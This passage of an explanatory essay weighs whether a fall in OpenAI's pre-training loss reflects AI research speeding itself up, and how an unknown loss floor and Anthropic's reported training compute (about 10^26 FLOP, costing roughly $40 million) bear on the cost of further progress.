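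If gw is right, the fall should slow down in 2027, once the backlog is used up. If AI research is speeding itself up, the fall should continue or get faster. Nine months of data is too little to distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly true.

METR found no matching break in ability on either of two indices that combine many tests. Its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long chains of reasoning, and that OpenAI improved this while its loss was flat and has improved the loss more recently. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming capable seven times faster. The change may still be important, because reinforcement learning may achieve more when it starts from a model with a lower loss.

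The data can't show how close developers are to the end of this kind of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list an unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki himself concedes. The floor matters a great deal for cost. Suppose that the loss starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.156, and that the exponent from the 2022 formula also applies to OpenAI's code. The effective compute needed for that fall depends almost entirely on the floor:

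| Floor | Error above the floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.54 | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.24 | 25-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.04 | Nearly 19,000-fold |

OpenAI's chart doesn't show what the improvement cost either. It plots the loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. A steep fall could come from much better algorithms, which would make superintelligence cheaper, or from much larger training runs, which would only show that OpenAI had spent more.

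Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They include models that were the best in the world when they came out. The trend in the largest training runs suggests 2 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic has reached the frontier with less computation than outsiders assumed. At $5 an hour for a Rubin chip running at a fifth of its 8-bit speed, 10^26 FLOP cost about $40 million.

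That price leaves out the experiments and failed runs before the final run. Developers already devote much of their computing to research, and automated researchers would have many more experiments to run. If the next improvements are hard to find, most of the extra cost will come from searching for them. Anthropic's figure for its finished models doesn't show how fast the cost of that search is growing.
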